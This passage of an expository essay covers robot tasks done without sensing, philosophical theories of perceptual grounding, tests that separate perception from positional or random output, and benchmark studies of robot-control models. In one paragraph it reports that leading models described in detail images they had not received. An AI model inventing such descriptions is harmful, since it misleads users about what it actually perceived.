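Without memory, the robot almost never reached the goal, even with the same sensor. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of travel. Memory helps because a single reading of the robot's own movement reveals little about a house, and the robot needs many readings together to tell where many of the walls are.

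The robot also always knew its position relative to the goal, which is a lot of information. A real robot that estimates its position by adding up its own movements gradually becomes less accurate. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a robot in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one, much as the timer-driven heater failed when the weather changed.

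### The least a robot must remember

Sakcak, Timperi, LaValle et al. (2023) ask how much of its past readings a robot needs to keep. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, they take the robot's sensors and motors as given and look for the smallest "brain" that can do a particular task. A brain here is a set of internal states and a rule for moving between them when a reading arrives.

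A set of states is sufficient if the current state and the next reading always determine the next state, and the states distinguish everything the task requires. A sufficient set is minimal if merging any of its states would make it insufficient. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022), an earlier version of the work, says more simply that removing anything from a minimal system makes the task unsolvable.

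One example is a ring-shaped building divided into rooms by red and green gates, with one gate of each colour in every room. An observer who sees only the colours of the gates a robot crosses can tell whether it has kept going the same way round. The colours alternate unless the robot turns back, in which case it crosses the same gate again and the same colour appears twice in a row.

To tell whether the robot has turned back, the observer needs four internal states: not started, last gate red, last gate green, and has turned back. Two states, "steady so far" and "has turned back", are not enough because the observer has to remember the last colour. For example, a robot that has crossed red then green and one that has crossed red, green, red are both steady so far, but if the next gate each crosses is green, only the first has turned back.

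A robot built to keep going the same way round needs only three, since it can avoid turning back. After a red gate it uses a motion that takes it through green gates only, and after a green gate it uses one that takes it through red gates only. It needs no information about which room it is in, how many rooms there are, or whether it is going clockwise.

Another example is an L-shaped corridor of unknown size. The robot starts at one end and can move right or up, and a sensor detects when it is blocked. To measure the corridor, the robot moves right until blocked, then up until blocked, and counts its steps. Until then, it has to keep track of every combination of position and corridor size that fits its readings so far.

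The robot needs its sensor for the other task, but not if it only has to reach the far end of the corridor. If neither arm is longer than 50 steps, it can move right 50 times and then up 50 times, and the walls will block any extra moves.

The theory shows that minimal brains exist under broad conditions, but Sakcak and colleagues say that finding them is an open problem. They also consider only whether a robot completes its task, and leave the trade-off between a small brain and a fast solution to later work.

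### Searching at random

Fixed plans like the one for the corridor depend on knowing a limit in advance. In *On Probabilistic Strategies for Robot Tasks*, Erdmann (1990) proposed making some of a robot's actions random and letting it try repeatedly when the uncertainty is too great for any plan to guarantee success within a set number of steps.

His main example is putting a peg into a hole. The robot uses position sensors to bring the peg close to the hole. The remaining error is too small for the sensors to measure, so the robot makes short random movements until the peg drops in, much as a person jiggles a key in a lock. If each movement has a 5% chance of success, the robot needs 20 on average and has a 99.4% chance of succeeding within 100.

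Random movements also protect against errors that the designer doesn't know about. If the sensor is always half a millimetre off, a robot that aims at the measured position of the hole will miss in the same way every time, but one that varies its aim randomly will sometimes cancel the error. A systematic search could do this too, if it covered the right area.

In what Erdmann calls a simple feedback loop, a robot moves towards the goal whenever its sensors show how to make progress, and moves at random only when they don't. He proved that if the robot gets closer on average from every position, the expected time to reach the goal is at most the greatest starting distance divided by the slowest average rate of progress. A robot that starts 30 steps away and gains on average at least a fifth of a step per move therefore needs at most 150 moves on average.

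If the same robot had no sensing and moved left or right by coin toss along a track with a wall at the far end, it would need about 900 moves on average to cover the 30 steps, because the time grows with the square of the distance. Even slight information about direction therefore saves a great deal of time over long distances, but much less over the last fraction of a millimetre, where Erdmann uses random movements.

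Erdmann tested the feedback loop on a real robot, which used position sensing and random movements to insert a peg into a hole. The method suits such tasks because a failed attempt does little harm and the peg stays in the hole once inserted. If each attempt could break the peg, even a 5% chance of success per attempt would be of little use.

### Two rooms that look the same

Random action can also help a robot that has a working sensor but can't tell two places apart. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms that look identical, each with a left door and a right door. In the first room only the left door opens, and in the second only the right. The robot earns a point when it opens a door, which takes it into the other room, and loses a point when it tries a locked door and stays where it is.

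A robot without memory has to follow the same rule in both rooms because they give the same reading. If it always goes left or always goes right, it gets through at most one door and then loses a point every turn. If it tosses a coin each turn, it picks the correct door half the time and breaks even.

The coin has to be fair. A robot that chooses left with probability p spends a fraction 1 − p of its time in the first room and p in the second, so it succeeds on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of its turns. This is 50% for a fair coin but only 18% if it chooses left nine times in ten, because it then spends most of its time in the second room, where left is wrong.

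Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan used a similar two-state example in 1994 to show that, for an agent without memory, a random policy can beat every fixed one. But a robot with one bit of memory can do better than by flipping a coin. If it alternates between left and right, it makes at most one mistake and then opens a door on every turn.

| Rule | Average points per turn in the long run |
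|---|---|
| Always the same door | −1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 |
| Alternate left and right | +1 |
| See which room it is and choose the right door | +1 |

The alternating robot ignores its sensor and scores as well in the long run as one that can tell the rooms apart. If a door jams once, the robot tries one locked door and then chooses the correct doors again. The coin substitutes for memory here, so a robot that can remember its last move doesn't need it.

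### Cells that sense and cells that guess

Bacteria also use random switching. A few cells in a colony of *E. coli*, for example, spontaneously enter a slow-growing state in which antibiotics are less likely to kill them. Most of the time these cells miss a chance to grow, but they are the ones that survive when an antibiotic arrives.

Randomness helps here because growth compounds. A plant might have two kinds of seed, one that produces four new seeds in a wet year and dies in a dry one, and another that does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely, a population with only one kind doubles per year on average, but the first bad year wipes it out. If every seed becomes one kind or the other by chance, half of a large population dies each year and the other half quadruples, so the population doubles every year whatever the weather.

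In 2005 the biophysicists Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared this strategy with sensing. In their model, the surroundings change at irregular intervals between several conditions, and each type of cell grows fastest in one of them. Cells that can sense detect the new condition and switch to the matching type, but maintaining the sensing machinery constantly slows their growth. Cells without the machinery avoid this slowdown and switch types at random, at fixed rates.

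Switching type at random has two other disadvantages for cells. Some cells keep switching to a slower-growing type even when conditions are steady. After conditions change, the few cells already of the type suited to the new conditions need time to outgrow the rest.

The best switching rate balances the two. A cell should switch from one type to another at a rate equal to the probability that the condition suited to the second type follows the condition suited to the first, divided by the average time the first condition lasts. If conditions last 100 hours on average, a cell should switch about once in 100 hours. Cells don't measure these quantities, but natural selection favours lineages whose rates fit past conditions. The rates therefore carry information about how the surroundings usually change, but not about their present state.

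To see when sensing is worth its cost, suppose that all conditions last equally long on average and that the right type always grows faster than the others by the same amount, Δ. Sensing is then the better strategy if its cost, c, satisfies

c < (1/τ) × [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/H) + I]

τ is the average time a condition lasts, H is how quickly sensing cells switch after conditions change, and I is the entropy of the next condition given the present one, using natural logarithms. If sensing cells respond instantly, the second logarithm is zero. With Δ equal to 1 per hour, the highest justified cost, as a share of Δ, is as follows:

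| Average time a condition lasts | Two conditions that take turns | Five conditions, with the next one equally likely to be any of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 17% | 23% |
| 200 hours | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 hours | 0.40% | 0.46% |

Sensing is more useful when the next condition is harder to predict. It is much less useful when conditions rarely change, because sensing machinery uses a cell's resources constantly, while most of the losses from guessing occur when conditions change. The formula assumes that conditions last long enough for the population to settle after a change, so it doesn't cover very rapid fluctuations.

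Cells can also combine the two strategies. In more recent models, cells that grow slowly switch type more often than cells that grow well. Their growth acts as a crude sensor, and the population copes better with diverse and rapidly changing conditions. This resembles Erdmann's feedback loop, in which the robot moves at random only when it isn't making progress.

A single robot can't copy the bacteria directly. Guessing works for them because the objective is the growth of the whole population, and the cells that guess wrong are expendable. A company with a thousand cheap probes might accept losing some of them this way, but the strategy would be unsuitable for an airliner.

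### What takes the place of sensing

In every case without sensing, the system relies on information from before it acts. Goldberg's algorithm needs the outline of the part, the corridor plan needs a maximum length, and natural selection has tuned the cells' switching rates to past conditions. This information has to remain true, because the system won't detect a change.

Something also has to remove errors or limit the harm they do. Jaws and walls turn many starting positions into one, a slowing paddle reduces timing errors, and a peg or a population can fail many times and still succeed. Neither the balanced broom nor the robot that had to catch a drifting ball has anything like this.

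| Method | What removes errors or makes them cheap | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing a part | The jaws turn many angles into one | A part of another shape, or one that sticks |
| Tilting a tray | The walls stop the object in a few places | Uneven friction |
| Bouncing a ball blind | A late ball meets a slower paddle | A knock that sends the ball past the paddle |
| Moving a fixed number of steps | Walls make extra steps harmless | A corridor longer than expected, or a ledge in place of a wall |
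| Searching for a hole at random | Each attempt is cheap and the hole holds the peg | A peg that breaks or jams |
| Alternating between two doors | A locked door puts the robot back in step | A third room that breaks the pattern |
| Switching type at random | Cells of the right type outgrow the rest | A very small population, or a condition that suits none of the types |

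## What separates grounded perception from random or positional output?

Goldberg's gripper straightens parts without measuring them, and in mild weather the thermostat that played back an old recording kept its room as steady as one with a working thermometer. Success is therefore weak evidence of perception. Perception depends on how a signal inside a machine is connected to the thing outside that it is supposed to represent. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of this connection, and broken instruments show how the accounts differ.

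A scrambled thermometer shows real temperatures from the past week in random order. A stopped clock shows three o'clock, and someone happens to look at it at three. The inverted thermometer from the heated room shows 40 − T when the temperature is T.

### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, rather than only to the people who use it. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells his example of a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A reader who knows no Chinese can look up a word, but the definition leads only to more Chinese words. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) notes that Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round. A heating program with a rule linking COLD to FURNACE has the same problem if nothing else gives the symbols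 meaning. COLD then refers to cold rooms only because a programmer reads it that way.

Harnad aimed this argument at programs built from symbols. Later writers have also applied it to other kinds of internal representation, according to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022).

In Harnad's solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, an object first produces an analogue copy on a sensory surface, such as an image on a retina. These copies let the system judge how alike two inputs are. The system then reduces them to the features that distinguish a category. The category's name is an elementary symbol, and the system can combine names to build other symbols. In his example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description alone.

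By this standard, the scrambled thermometer and the stopped clock are not grounded, because the thermometer's reading doesn't depend on the current state of the room and the clock's doesn't depend on the current time. The inverted thermometer is grounded, because warm rooms reliably produce low readings. A system could use "19" as its name for 21 degrees, so the reading is wrong only for a person or controller that takes it as the actual temperature.

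Harnad's account therefore explains how a symbol connects to the world better than it explains what makes a symbol wrong. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) similarly argues that physical reference of Harnad's kind does not settle the general problem of "aboutness", or how one thing can be about another. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* goes further and calls the grounding problem ill-posed, because it assumes that intelligence runs on a ready-made system of symbols.

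### Information, and the function of carrying it

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), explains information in terms of lawful dependence rather than symbols. A signal carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is exactly 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but lower given that knowledge alone. If Dretske's room and yours are both at 72 °F, his thermometer carries information only about his room, because it would still read 72 if yours were colder.

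Dretske's requirement of certainty is stricter than mutual information, which counts partial dependence. Under it, the coin camera that is right nine times in ten never carries the information that the coin is heads. One of Dretske's several reasons for requiring certainty is that if 91% were enough, a message could pass through two links that each met the standard and arrive with a reliability of only 83%. The information would be lost even though each link had passed it on. He also argues that nobody knows a ball drawn from a bag is red just because 94 of the 100 balls in it are. An obvious objection is that hardly any real signal meets this standard. Dretske replies that only relevant alternatives count, but it is difficult to say which alternatives are relevant.

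A clock stopped at three carries no information about the time, even at three o'clock, because it shows three at every other time too. The scrambled thermometer also carries no information about the temperature, even when it happens to show the right one. The inverted thermometer carries complete information, because a reading of 19 always means the room is at 21.

Information in this sense can't be false, so it can't by itself explain mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows why a purely causal theory has the same difficulty. Suppose cats usually cause Joan to think "cat", but one evening a small fox does. If the thought means whatever causes it, it means "cat or small fox", and Joan has made no mistake.

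Dretske later answered that a representation has the function of carrying certain information, and it can be wrong because things can fail to perform their functions. A clock's function is to show the time, so a clock stopped at three misrepresents the time at four and is right at three only by luck. An inverted thermometer that was built to show the temperature T but reads 40 − T misrepresents it at every temperature except 20 degrees.

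It can be hard to say what a mechanism's function is, however. Some ocean bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen and contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field, guiding the bacteria down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held above them leads them up into oxygenated water, where they die. The magnets have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection can't settle which function they have, because it favoured bacteria that reached the sediment by following the field.

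Dretske first responded that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing can represent it determinately. But that seems to rule out mistakes by innate senses, and he later dropped it as a general requirement. Many philosophers would not count the magnets as representations, but Artiga argues in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many simple detectors represent things and can misrepresent them.

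### What a signal is for

In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. The slap means danger here and now, because diving helped the beavers' ancestors when there was danger and wasted their energy when there was none. In general, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to work in the way that led selection or learning to preserve it.

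A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. On Millikan's theory, the frog's internal signal means "food" because snapping benefited its ancestors only when the thing fed them. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has therefore made a mistake, even if its eyes worked properly. The signal doesn't need to be very reliable, since it only has to have matched the condition often enough to benefit the system that uses it. A camera that is right nine times in ten would be reliable enough.

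Whether the inverted thermometer is wrong depends on the controller. If the controller developed with that thermometer and turns on the furnace at high readings, a reading of 21 correctly represents a room at 19 degrees. If the controller developed with an ordinary thermometer and the inversion came later, the same reading misrepresents the room. Goodwin's robot with the backwards compass had the same problem. The scrambled thermometer usually misrepresents the room, and when it is right, any success is an accident, as with the stopped clock.

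Critics object that this gives some signals the wrong content. Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which have a mutation that produces an internal state in response to red. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and happen to avoid predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Pietroski thinks the state represents red. On Millikan's theory, it must represent something to do with the absence of predators, because that absence kept the kimu alive.

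A thermometer gets its function from the intentions of the people who made it, and those intentions are already about temperature. They are enough to determine when the thermometer has failed, but they don't explain how anything comes to be about temperature. Learning could give a machine's signals functions that nobody intended, if the signals persist because of what they help the machine do.

Engineers can leave much of this unresolved. The working definition of grounded perception combines Dretske's interest in dependence with Millikan's interest in use, but requires neither a particular history nor a correct signal. The inverted thermometer qualifies because its reading still depends on the temperature, while the stopped clock doesn't qualify even when it shows the right time.

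### Does perception have to be accurate?

The psychologist Donald Hoffman, with Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash, has argued that evolution shaped our senses to guide action while hiding what the world is really like. They call this the interface theory of perception, after the computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon helps someone open or delete a file, although the file is neither blue nor rectangular.

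A frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty water illustrates the argument. Suppose pools come in eleven levels of saltiness, and the eggs do best in the middle, with payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog can see only two colours. It could see the five freshest levels as red and the rest as green, which preserves the order of the levels. Or it could see the five middle levels as green and both extremes as red, which loses that order. Now suppose the frog also eats larvae, and the payoff for food falls steadily from 10 in the freshest pools to 0 in the saltiest.

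| What the frog sees | Average payoff for eggs | Average payoff for food |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–5 red, 6–11 green | Red 9.2, green 11 | Red 8, green 2.5 |
| Levels 4–8 green, the rest red | Red 4, green 17.6 | Red 5, green 5 |

For laying eggs, the colours that mix up fresh and salty pools are much more useful. For finding food they are useless.

Hoffman's group concentrated on cases with a single payoff function. In their simulations, senses tuned to the payoff drove accurate ones to extinction. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues then proved a general theorem about two strategies in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. An organism with the "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, then picks the option for which that state has the highest payoff. An organism with the "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all possible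 states, weighted by probability, and picks the option with the highest average.

Suppose a red berry has a 60% chance of being a kind worth 10 points and a 40% chance of being worthless, while a purple berry has a 60% chance of being worth 8 and a 40% chance of being worth 9. The truth strategy compares 10 with 8 and picks the red berry, which is worth 6 on average. The fitness-only strategy compares 6 with 8.4 and picks the purple one.

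The theorem assumes that the organism's senses are fixed and that it knows the payoffs, how likely each state of the world is, and how states produce sensations. Both strategies therefore use the same sensations and the same probabilities. The truth strategy loses because it discards every possibility except the most likely one. An organism that kept all the probabilities and chose the best average payoff would be using the fitness-only strategy. The theorem is a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but it doesn't show that an organism could do without information about the world.

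*Objects of consciousness*, which sets out the interface theory, includes a critic's question: if truth doesn't help, why do we have perceptual systems at all, and not "kaleidoscope eyes"? The theory's answer is that something in the objective world triggers the perception of a lion, even if that something does not resemble a lion. On this theory, perception is still grounded in the sense that it depends on the world. A kaleidoscope would produce random output, and nobody in this debate thinks that evolution favours that.

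*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) adds that payoffs rarely preserve the structure of the world, such as the order of the pools from fresh to salty. But an animal has many payoffs to consider. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) tests whether accurate perception would evolve if goals kept changing while the senses stayed the same.

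Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 agents and a resource that came in eleven quantities. Each agent inherited a rule that assigned red or green to each quantity. In each of 100 rounds, the agent saw between two and eleven options, calculated which colour had the higher expected payoff for the current task, and chose an option of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and each of an offspring's eleven colour assignments had a 0.1% chance of mutating. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of tasks, with 1,500 generations per run. They counted a rule as accurate if all the quantities of one colour were smaller than all those of the other.

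With one task, accurate rules ended up the most common in only 8% of runs, and they did so mostly because the best quantities happened to lie at one end of the range. The figure was 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible rules are accurate by this definition, so chance can't explain the result. Berke and colleagues also excluded payoffs that steadily rose or fell, like the frog's payoff for food, because these would have trivially favoured accurate rules.

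The result assumes that perception doesn't change with goals. If the frog saw one set of colours when it was hungry and another when it was ready to lay eggs, each set could be tuned to its own payoff. Psychologists disagree about how far human goals affect what people see. One well-known experiment found that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect vanished when later researchers gave participants another explanation for the backpack. Berke and colleagues therefore present their conclusion as conditional.

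A mathematical proof in Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* accounts for both sides' results. If an organism has to use the same senses for every task, selection favours senses that distinguish exactly those states of the world that at least one task requires it to tell apart. With one task this can produce an interface like the frog's, and with many varied tasks it can produce an accurate picture. If the organism can't have enough different sensations to make all these distinctions, the ones that matter most across its tasks take priority. It loses nothing by failing to sense differences that affect none of its tasks.

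Even a single goal can require sensing more than the payoff. Dalla Riva credits Anderson (2015) with the point that an animal trying to keep something at the right level has to know whether it is too high or too low. If a thermostat's thermometer showed only "comfortable" or "uncomfortable", it would show exactly how well the heating was doing, but not whether the furnace should be turned on or off.

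### Breaking the link and measuring the loss

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that theories like Millikan's cover only things with the right history, such as natural selection. They want to determine what information means to a system from how the system works now. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. They use a thought experiment to identify it.

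Let p(x,y) be the probability that the system starts in state x and its environment in state y. The experimenter replaces this with p(x)p(y), which keeps the statistics of each but removes any correlation between them. The system then runs for some time under both conditions, and the value of the information is the difference in its viability, V:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Some birds hide food and remember where. To scramble this information, the experimenter moves the birds between forests at random. The birds still have their memories and every forest still has hidden food, but the memories no longer match where the food is. More birds die over the next year, so the information was valuable to them. Swapping rocks between fields, by contrast, makes almost no difference to how quickly they crumble. Even a hurricane lasts about as well over an hour in different surroundings, provided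 it still has a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere.

Not all correlation is useful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and another 1,000 bits that don't affect its survival. To separate them, the experimenter scrambles as much of the information as possible without changing the system's viability. This leaves only the bit about food, which is the semantic information.

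The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if its signals were scrambled. The inverted thermometer is another example, since random readings controlled the room's temperature better than inverted ones did.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly measure viability by low entropy because that measure applies to any physical system. They acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still be in the wrong state, and that the scientist, not the system, chooses the measure. An engineer can choose a more specific measure, such as how often the machine achieves its objective. If the machine keeps taking readings, the experimenter has to keep scrambling them, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat as a separate version of the method.

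In the heated room in mild weather, shuffling the working thermometer's readings would have the same effect as using the random thermometer, a third of whose readings were below 20. The room would be in range about half the time instead of all the time, so sensing increases the time in range by about 50 percentage points.

That figure depends on which readings the experimenter shuffles. When it is 0 degrees outside, about two thirds of the readings are below 20, so shuffling them among themselves would still give the right average temperature. If the experimenter mixes equal numbers of mild-weather and cold-weather readings, the heater runs half the time in both, and the room averages 25 degrees in mild weather and 15 in cold. Shuffling within one kind of weather measures the value of knowing the temperature from moment to moment, while shuffling across both also includes the value of the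 information the readings give about the weather.

### Four changes that tell the systems apart

The same idea works as a practical test. Suppose three robots each have to pick up a red cup from one of four places on a shelf. The first locates the cup with a camera, the second picks a place at random, and the third always reaches for the leftmost place. An experimenter can make four changes.

| Change | Robot that locates the cup | Robot that picks at random | Robot that always reaches left |
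|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the camera image, then move the cup | Reaches for the old place | Picks as before | Reaches left |
| Show images from other episodes | Reaches where the cup was in those episodes | Picks as before | Reaches left |
| Replace the cup with a blue bowl | Stops or keeps searching | Picks as before | Reaches left |
| Move the cup, with the camera working | Reaches for the new place | Picks as before | Reaches left |

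Only the robot that locates the cup changes its behaviour, and it fails in the first two tests because it uses its camera.

Repeating an identical scene usually separates the random robot from the one that always reaches left, since only the random one varies. But a computer's random numbers normally follow from a starting value, so they repeat exactly if the experimenter restarts the program with the same value. A positional robot can also vary if it works through the four places in a fixed order. A robot that sees poorly may look random on any single attempt, so the experimenter needs enough attempts to check whether the proportion of reaches to each place changes with the position of the cup.

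Freezing the camera image shows whether the robot relies on new images, but only if the cup moves after the freeze. Otherwise, the robot can succeed by remembering where it saw the cup. The robot may also fail because it has never encountered a frozen image. Images from other episodes are less likely to cause this problem because each is a real view of the shelf.

Neither test shows what in the image the robot responds to. Moving only the cup is more informative. If the cup stands on a tray and the experimenter moves both, the robot may be following the tray. Replacing the cup with another object shows whether the robot distinguishes the cup from other objects or reaches for anything on the shelf.

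Replacing a frog's prey with a pellet would show that the frog's signal responds to small, dark, moving things, because the frog would snap at the pellet too. This test wouldn't settle whether the signal means "food" or "small dark thing", because that depends on which theory of content is right. Moving a magnet changes where magnetic bacteria swim, but moving the oxygen without changing the field would not. The bacteria's internal magnets are therefore grounded in the field, and lead them to the right place only while the field points towards the sediment.

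A robot can pass a test of whether its reach moves with the cup and still be inaccurate. It would pass even if it always reached one place to the right of the cup. A robot whose behaviour doesn't change may still register the change internally. The right-hand vane on Lion Air flight 610 was measuring the angle of attack correctly, but a test would have shown that MCAS's commands didn't respond to it. Such tests show which information a system uses in the conditions tried.

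### What a system could score without looking

Researchers often have only a score from which to judge whether a system is perceiving its input. The right baseline for that score is the score of the best rule that ignores the input, which is the same quantity as R, the best open-loop reward in the formula of Majumdar and colleagues. When each question has four options, this baseline can be higher than the 25% a system gets by choosing at random with equal probability, so a score above 25% is not enough to show perception. Suppose the cup is in the leftmost place in 40% of episodes and in each of the other three in 20%. The robot that always reaches left scores 40% without a camera.

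The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose a robot would succeed 25% of the time by choosing at random and 40% of the time by always reaching left. A score of 45% over 100 episodes is more than four standard errors above the random baseline, but only about one above the always-left baseline, which could easily be luck. A score of 55% is 40% of the possible improvement over random choice, but only 25% of the possible improvement over always reaching left.

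Shuffling images between episodes measures how much a particular robot relies on its camera. If the cup is on the left in 40% of episodes and in each of three other places in 20%, a robot that always finds the cup with a working camera scores 100%. With images from other episodes, it succeeds only when the cup was in the same place in both, which has a probability of 0.4² + 3 × 0.2², or 28%. Its score therefore drops by 72 points. The camera's advantage over the best strategy without a camera is smaller, at 60 points, because a robot designed to work without one would reach left every time and succeed in 40% of episodes.

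The best blind rule can be more complicated. If the cup moves one place to the right after each episode, returning to the left after the fourth place, each place is correct a quarter of the time, but a robot that follows the same order scores 100%. In a written test about pictures, the wording of a question may make the likely answer guessable without the picture. Researchers can look for such patterns by training a system on everything except the sensor's input and testing it on new items.

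Evaluators can remove any advantage from favoring one position by presenting each four-option question four times, with the correct option in a different place each time, and giving credit only if the system is right all four times. Always choosing the first option then scores zero, and guessing at random each time scores about 0.4%.

Scores below the baseline can also be informative. If the cup is on the left 40% of the time and in each of the other places 20% of the time, any rule for choosing a place that ignores the scene should score between 20% and 40% in the long run. A robot that consistently scores zero must be using information about where the cup is, as the controller with the inverted camera did.

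However, a robot that scores exactly at the baseline may still be able to see. Suppose it can recognise the cup only in the second place, and reaches for the third place whenever it doesn't see the cup. It succeeds when the cup is in either of those places, so it scores 40%, the same as a robot that always reaches left. But its choices contain 0.72 bits of information about the cup's position, and moving the cup from the second place to the third would change where it reaches.

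## Do robots driven by learned models act on what they see?

Researchers have run versions of the red-cup tests on robots controlled by neural networks, mostly in simulation. Many of these robots reached for the place where an object had stood during training, although their cameras worked and they scored above 90% on the standard benchmark.

Roboticists call such a network a vision-language-action model. It converts vision and language input into motor control, according to Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. At each step it receives one or more camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and usually the position of the robot's arm. It outputs how far to shift and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it. Many models output a batch of movements and take new input only after the robot has carried out some of them, so the robot is open-loop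 in between.

### How imitation can teach a path

Researchers usually train these models on demonstrations. A person steers the arm through a task, and the network learns to output the person's movements from the images and the instruction. LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark, has 130 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different positions.

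Demonstrations like these fit two rules equally well, "move to the bottle" and "move to this point on the table". Suppose the bottle's position along a line varies with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the gripper can grasp the bottle when its aim is off by up to 2 centimetres. A robot that always reaches for the average position will succeed 95% of the time. Learning to locate the bottle would raise the success rate by at most five percentage points, so training does little to make the network learn this, and a success rate above 90% is not evidence that it has learned to locate the bottle.

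A network that follows a stored path may still need its camera to identify the task and track how far along the path the arm is. It could recognise a scene from the image and then produce the movements that went with that scene in training. The image would then determine which path the arm follows, but the path would end at a memorised position.

### Answering with the picture withheld

Researchers found similar shortcuts in earlier systems by testing models without images. In embodied question answering, a simulated agent receives a question such as "What colour is the car?" and has to move through a house to find the answer. In 2018 Ankesh Anand and colleagues trained models on the questions alone. On the dataset then in use, a simple model of this kind did better than the published agents except when those agents started very close to the object. A model can do well without images by learning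 which answers are common, such as "grey" if most cars in the dataset are grey.

A year later Jesse Thomason, Daniel Gordon and Yonatan Bisk tested agents with some of their inputs removed on three datasets of visual navigation and question answering. Some of these agents beat the published baselines, by up to 29 percentage points. Thomason and his colleagues recommended that researchers routinely report scores for agents with inputs removed.

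Models that answer questions about pictures have the same problem. In 2025 Ellis Brown and colleagues trained a language model on some of a benchmark's questions, without the images, and tested it on the rest. All four benchmarks they examined, including one about spatial relations in videos, contained patterns that a model could exploit without visual input. In 2026 Mohammad Asadi and colleagues reported that a model had ranked first on a chest X-ray benchmark without seeing any X-rays. They also found that leading models would describe in detail images they hadn't received.

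A model that scores well without images may still use them when they are available, so robot researchers have more often tested models by leaving the camera on and changing the scene.

### Moving the bottle

Zhou and colleagues tested three widely used models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 episodes per task. They changed one thing at a time: the appearance of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task, or the surroundings. They report that the success rate fell from above 90% to 0.0%.

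In one task, the researchers instructed a robot arm to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still put the dressing in the basket.

The empty grasp is the best evidence that the robot was following a stored path. Grasping the soup is weaker evidence, because a robot that could see a container but couldn't tell one product from another would have done the same. The nonsense instruction is also weaker evidence, because it tests whether the network uses words, and a network that recognises the scene may not need them.

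The fall to zero did not happen under every change. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, reproduce the benchmark's leaderboard, and averaging its scores over LIBERO's four groups of test tasks gives these success rates:

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
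| Positions of the objects | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| The task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A robot replaying a stored path would produce much of this pattern. It would still succeed if the bottle changed colour but fail if the bottle swapped places with another object, which is how the leaderboard tests position. OpenVLA averages 52% overall, even though it never succeeded when objects swapped places or the task changed.

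The bottom row is less trustworthy than the others. LIBERO's software takes the instruction from a file's name, but the benchmark changes only the file's contents. With the usual software, a robot would therefore receive the old instruction while being tested on the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't establish which instruction the models on the leaderboard had received. They cite an independent re-evaluation in which π0.5 rose from 4% to 26% on changed tasks once it was given the new goal. Those figures come from an online discussion thread, and Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat the runs. The position row doesn't have this problem, because moving the objects leaves the instruction correct.

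### Moving the camera

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven factors across ten models. Their headline finding is that success can drop from 95% to below 30%, but the models differed a great deal. These are the success rates for six of them, leaving out the rewording of instructions:

| Model | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Image noise | Lighting | Background | Objects added or moved |
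|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 19.3% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 76.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
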